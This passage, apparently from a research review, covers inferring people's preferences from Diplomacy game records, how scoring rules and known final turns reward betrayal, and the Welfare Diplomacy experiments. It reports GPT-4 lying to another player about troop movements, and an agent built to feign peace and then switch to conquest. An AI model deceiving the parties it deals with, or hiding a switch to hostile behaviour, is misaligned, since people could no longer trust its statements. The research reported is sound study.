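Later work has looked for assumptions that are believable but still strong enough to be useful. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the impossibility result and assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried adding one of two further assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, a neural network learns from those tasks how the person plans, then uses this to infer what the person wants in the others.

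One study tested learning people's biases from their behavior, using simulated people who moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network's inaccuracy did far more harm than this improvement could offset. A Diplomacy version might pay players for their score in some games and use those games to interpret the rest. But players paid for points can still hold grudges, so the researchers wouldn't fully know what the players wanted even in the paid games.

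A more common approach is to assume that people choose better actions more often, with some random error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of this kind as wrong in most applications, and examines how wrong each can be before it leads to false conclusions about preferences.

Players also improve with practice, which makes their choices harder to interpret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average shortfall from the best possible play shrinks toward zero. In general, an observer can work out only which action the learner prefers in each situation. An observer could tell that France preferred taking Munich, but not how many points it would have given up to keep its promise. An observer who assumes the usual kind of random error can make more precise estimates, but their accuracy depends on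 how often the learner has been in each situation, and Diplomacy positions rarely repeat.

### Rules that make betrayal pay

France's seven-point gain comes from the scoring rule. If the survivors shared the draw equally, each would get 20% whether or not France took Munich. France could instead gain by eliminating the four-centre power, which would raise each remaining player's share to 25%. Players disagree about whether this is a real incentive. One argument in *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, a webDiplomacy forum thread, is that a smaller draw is better only if the site ranks people across games.

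In another thread, *Moderate scoring systems*, a player complains that sum-of-squares scoring gives powers with one or two centres almost no reason to fight for survival and leads strong powers to fight over centres with no strategic value. The arithmetic supports this. If the squares add up to 250, a power with two centres scores 1.6%, and going from nine centres to ten is worth several times that. The hobby blog post *how to play diplomacy part 3 corrections* (2018) also says that scoring systems greatly affect how people approach a game.

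webDiplomacy uses both rules, according to Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, and pays out from a pot of points that the players bet at the start. Anyone who studies betrayal in its records should therefore separate the games by scoring rule. Otherwise a group of players may look ruthless only because they prefer games that reward taking one more centre.

A known final turn matters at least as much. Suppose that Germany would retaliate if the game went on, and that this would cost France 15 points. If the chance of another turn is $c$, attacking for a gain of 7 points pays only when

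$$7 > 15c$$

or when $c$ is below about 47%. In the no-press tournament with Diplodocus, the chance that a game would continue was never below 60% at the start of a game year, so France would do better to keep its promise. With an announced final turn, $c$ is zero and the attack pays. France's preferences are the same in both cases.

Final turns are common outside research too. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* says that time runs out in most face-to-face games and practically all tournament systems then count centres. The undated *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* describes a player taking five or six centres on the last move by arrangement with another player. A program that looked only at the orders would probably count this gift as a betrayal.

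The effects of anonymity and turn length are less clear. Hiding players' names protects their reputations, which should make betrayal less risky. Short turns leave less time to check a rumour, so more attacks may come from mistaken beliefs. In *Playing mean*, Drmola and Kleiner (2024) studied games in which students played anonymously and had a full workday for each turn. They suggest that anonymity may have loosened social inhibitions, but they had no games with named players or shorter turns for comparison, and they say the effect of the slow pace is unknown.

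### Welfare Diplomacy and a reward for peace

Mukobi and colleagues changed the scoring to see whether players would cooperate more. In Welfare Diplomacy, a player may keep fewer units than centres, and earns points each year for the difference. The game lasts a fixed number of years, nobody wins outright, and player $i$'s final score is

$$W_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (C_{i,t} - U_{i,t})$$

where $C_{i,t}$ and $U_{i,t}$ are the player's centres and units after the winter of year $t$. Five centres with five units earn nothing, while five centres with no units earn five points a year. All seven players can therefore do well by dividing the map and disarming, although a player without units is easy to attack.

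Under these rules, betrayal is less attractive to France but still possible. Taking Munich in the final fall turn adds one point to France's score, but keeping an army for the previous three winters just to do this would have reduced it by three. The attack raises France's score overall if several of its neighbours' centres are undefended.

The researchers proved that mutual disarmament can be an equilibrium in a simplified version of the game if the other players punish anyone who attacks. The exception is disarmament exactly two years before the end, when a player can capture enough undefended centres to profit before the others can retaliate.

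The players in the experiments were language models, not people. Most of the games lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn and five games for each condition. In Welfare Diplomacy, models took far fewer centres from each other than in the standard game. GPT-4 divided up the neutral centres, soon began disbanding its units, and rarely tried to enter occupied territory. In the standard game, it planned attacks and sometimes lied about them. As Austria, it assured Russia that it was leaving Galicia demilitarised while ordering a second army into it.

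Mukobi and colleagues then added an agent that acted peacefully until the others had few units left or three years had passed, then switched to a policy trained for conquest. One such agent was enough to exploit the rest. In one game, Germany captured an English home centre, but England, which had no units left, still called it heartening that powers such as Germany were upholding their pacts.

The results show how much the rules can change the same model's behaviour. Someone who saw only its peaceful games might conclude that GPT-4 valued peace, while its standard games would suggest that it was willing to deceive for territory. The results aren't evidence that people would disarm, because GPT-4 fought much less than people usually do even in the standard game, and the models' prompts explained the rules of whichever version they were playing.

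Diplomacy players who commented on the new rules expected more stable alliances and more disarmament. But they thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and keep it, and they still expected betrayals near the end. They hadn't played this version of the game, and there is no archive of experienced people playing it, so their predictions remain guesses.

### From the game to the rest of life

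The records are useful evidence about people because players care enough about the result to spend weeks on a game, they bargain in their own words, and their orders show what they did after making a promise. The records also contain millions of messages and orders. By comparison, in a standard laboratory test such as the ultimatum game, one person makes a single offer to share some money and another accepts or rejects it.

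Diplomacy players have partly shared and partly opposed interests. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), most real interactions are like this. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) includes alliance politics among these mixed-motive settings and argues that they are worth studying because some problems of trust and commitment arise only in them.

Mukobi and colleagues point out that standard Diplomacy is zero-sum across all its players. France and Germany can both gain from an alliance, but only at the other players' expense. The records are therefore much better evidence of how people form coalitions against others than of how a whole group finds an agreement that benefits everyone.

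The case against applying the results outside the game is stronger. The players are hobbyists who chose a game known for betrayal, so they may not be typical even of people who play board games. The rules also allow lying, and everyone who plays accepts this. A player who is betrayed loses some points and may be upset for the evening, but doesn't lose a job or savings. Someone who would never cheat a business partner could therefore betray an ally in the game without feeling that they had done anything wrong.

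If the player controlling France had kept their promise on the last turn of an anonymous game, that would be slightly better evidence of their preferences, because they would have had no points or reputation to gain by keeping it. But they might also have run out of time or failed to notice that Munich was open.

Drmola and Kleiner compared play with a measure taken outside the game. They observed 258 students in 38 games over three years, and 140 of them filled in a questionnaire on social dominance, meaning approval of some groups ranking above others. Panels of senior students read the messages and orders and rated each player for aggression, betrayal, manipulation and domination. The questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with these ratings, from 0.11 for betrayal to 0.16 for manipulation, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

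The researchers suggest that players mostly didn't "play as themselves", but the study can't show this. With 140 people, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from about −0.06 to 0.27, so a weak link remains possible. The questionnaire also covers attitudes to equality between groups, and someone can believe in equality and still break promises. A measure of honesty in situations with real consequences would be a better test. Still, the result is a reason not to judge people's character from their games.

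Players with higher betrayal ratings tended to finish with more centres (a correlation of 0.48). Part of this correlation comes from how betrayal was measured, because taking territory from an ally counted as betrayal and also added to the player's centres. But it fits the simplest explanation of France's attack, that people betray allies in Diplomacy because the game rewards it.

The table sorts possible uses of the records by how well the evidence supports them.

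| Use of the records | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting orders in new games with the same rules and similar players | Supported | Nothing beyond a test on unseen games |
| Learning the conventions that allies use to coordinate | Supported | Nothing, for the forms of the game in the records |
| Describing how often allies attack each other under a given scoring rule | Supported | Nothing, if the records show the rule and the measure of betrayal is clear |
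| Designing an agent that people accept as a partner | With further evidence | Games with people, who then say whom they would ally with again |
| Measuring how far scoring, end dates or anonymity cause betrayal | With further evidence | Games in which researchers assign the rules at random |
| Explaining why a player betrayed an ally | With further evidence | The player's own account at the time, and tests that change one motive |
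| Judging a player's honesty outside the game | Unsupported | Evidence that the same people act alike in both settings |
| Predicting how diplomats or business partners will behave | Unsupported | Records of those people, with real consequences |
| Teaching an agent what people value in general | Unsupported | A justified theory of how choices reflect values, and evidence from ordinary life |
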